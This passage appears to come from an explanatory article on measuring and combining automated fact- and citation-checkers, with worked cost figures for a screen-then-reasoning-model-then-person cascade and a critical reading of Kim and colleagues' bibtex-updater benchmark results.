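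Missing answers can also distort a comparison by accident. DeepSeek-R1's false-positive rate on citations seemed to fall from 62.3% on one set of references to 31.9% on another. But technical errors prevented it from answering 180 of the 831 requests on the second set, and the scoring treated these as abstentions. To guard against such effects, Kim and colleagues also calculate the rate with every abstention counted as a flag. Their reference-checking program, bibtex-updater, wrongly flagged 5.6% of the correct references on which it reached a verdict. When abstentions counted as flags, the rate was 14.0% of all correct references.

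### Checking in stages

A system can combine several checkers in a cascade. A quick screen checks every claim, a slower reasoning model examines the claims the screen flags, and a search or a person resolves those still in doubt. Each stage handles fewer claims than the one before, which keeps the cost of the later checks manageable.

Whether a stage saves money depends on how much a false claim costs. In the same set of 1,000 claims, the same screen flags 45 of the 50 false claims and 95 of the 950 sound ones. If the reasoning checker upholds the flag on 80% of those 45 false claims and 20% of those 95 sound ones, it passes 36 false claims and 19 sound ones to a person and clears the other 85. The screen costs a tenth of a cent per claim, the reasoning checker 2 cents, and the person, who we assume never makes a mistake, $3.

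| Arrangement | Claims the person checks | Cost of checking | False claims released | Cheapest if each false claim costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 0 | $0 | 50 | Under $5 |
| Screen, reasoning checker, person | 55 | $169 | 14 | $5 to $28 |
| Screen, person | 140 | $421 | 5 | $28 to $516 |
| Person only | 1,000 | $3,000 | 0 | Over $516 |

The reasoning checker costs $2.80 and saves $255 of the person's time, but it clears nine false claims that the person would have caught. If each of those does more than $28 of damage, the system should skip the reasoning checker and send all 140 flags to the person. If a single error is very expensive, even the screen loses more money than it saves, because it misses five false claims that no later stage of the cascade can catch.

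If nobody is available to review flags, the system has to withhold claims. Withholding all 140 flagged claims gives 86% coverage and a selective risk of 0.6%. Withholding only the 55 whose flags the reasoning checker confirms gives 94.5% coverage and a selective risk of 1.5%. Using the checker therefore releases 76 more sound claims and nine more false ones, which is worthwhile if a false claim does less than about eight times as much harm as a sound one does good.

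Searching for evidence can reduce the number of claims a person has to check. If searches at 10 cents each correctly settled 30 of the remaining 55 claims, the person would check the other 25, and this last stage would cost about $80 instead of $165. But a search only helps with claims for which evidence can be found.

These figures depend on the second checker being reasonably good at clearing sound claims that the first one flagged. That is harder than clearing ordinary sound claims, because the second checker may make the same mistake for the same reason. The second checker's error rates therefore have to come from tests on claims that the first has already flagged.

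Kim and colleagues tested a slightly different cascade. Bibtex-updater first sorted 1,119 references into 498 correct, 384 false and 237 uncertain, and only the uncertain ones went to a language model with search tools. When Sonnet 4.6 was the second-stage model and references that neither stage could settle were counted as false, recall was 99.0% and the false-positive rate was 3.7%. If 2% of references were false, only about 35% of flags would be correct at those rates, so a person would still have to check the flagged references.

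The researchers treat this result as an upper limit because they developed bibtex-updater alongside the benchmark. Their counts suggest that the language model contributed very little. Sonnet 4.6 confirmed only two of the 237 uncertain references as correct, so flagging all 237 without using the model would have given almost the same recall and false-positive rate. GPT-5.1 confirmed 11, and the published rates imply that at least ten of those references were false.

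The mix of references probably explains this. At least 216 of the 237 uncertain references were false, so a second stage that flagged nearly everything was bound to score well. If only 2% of all references were false, most of the uncertain ones could well be correct, and the second stage would have to recognize them. It received at most 21 correct references in the benchmark, too few to show whether it can.
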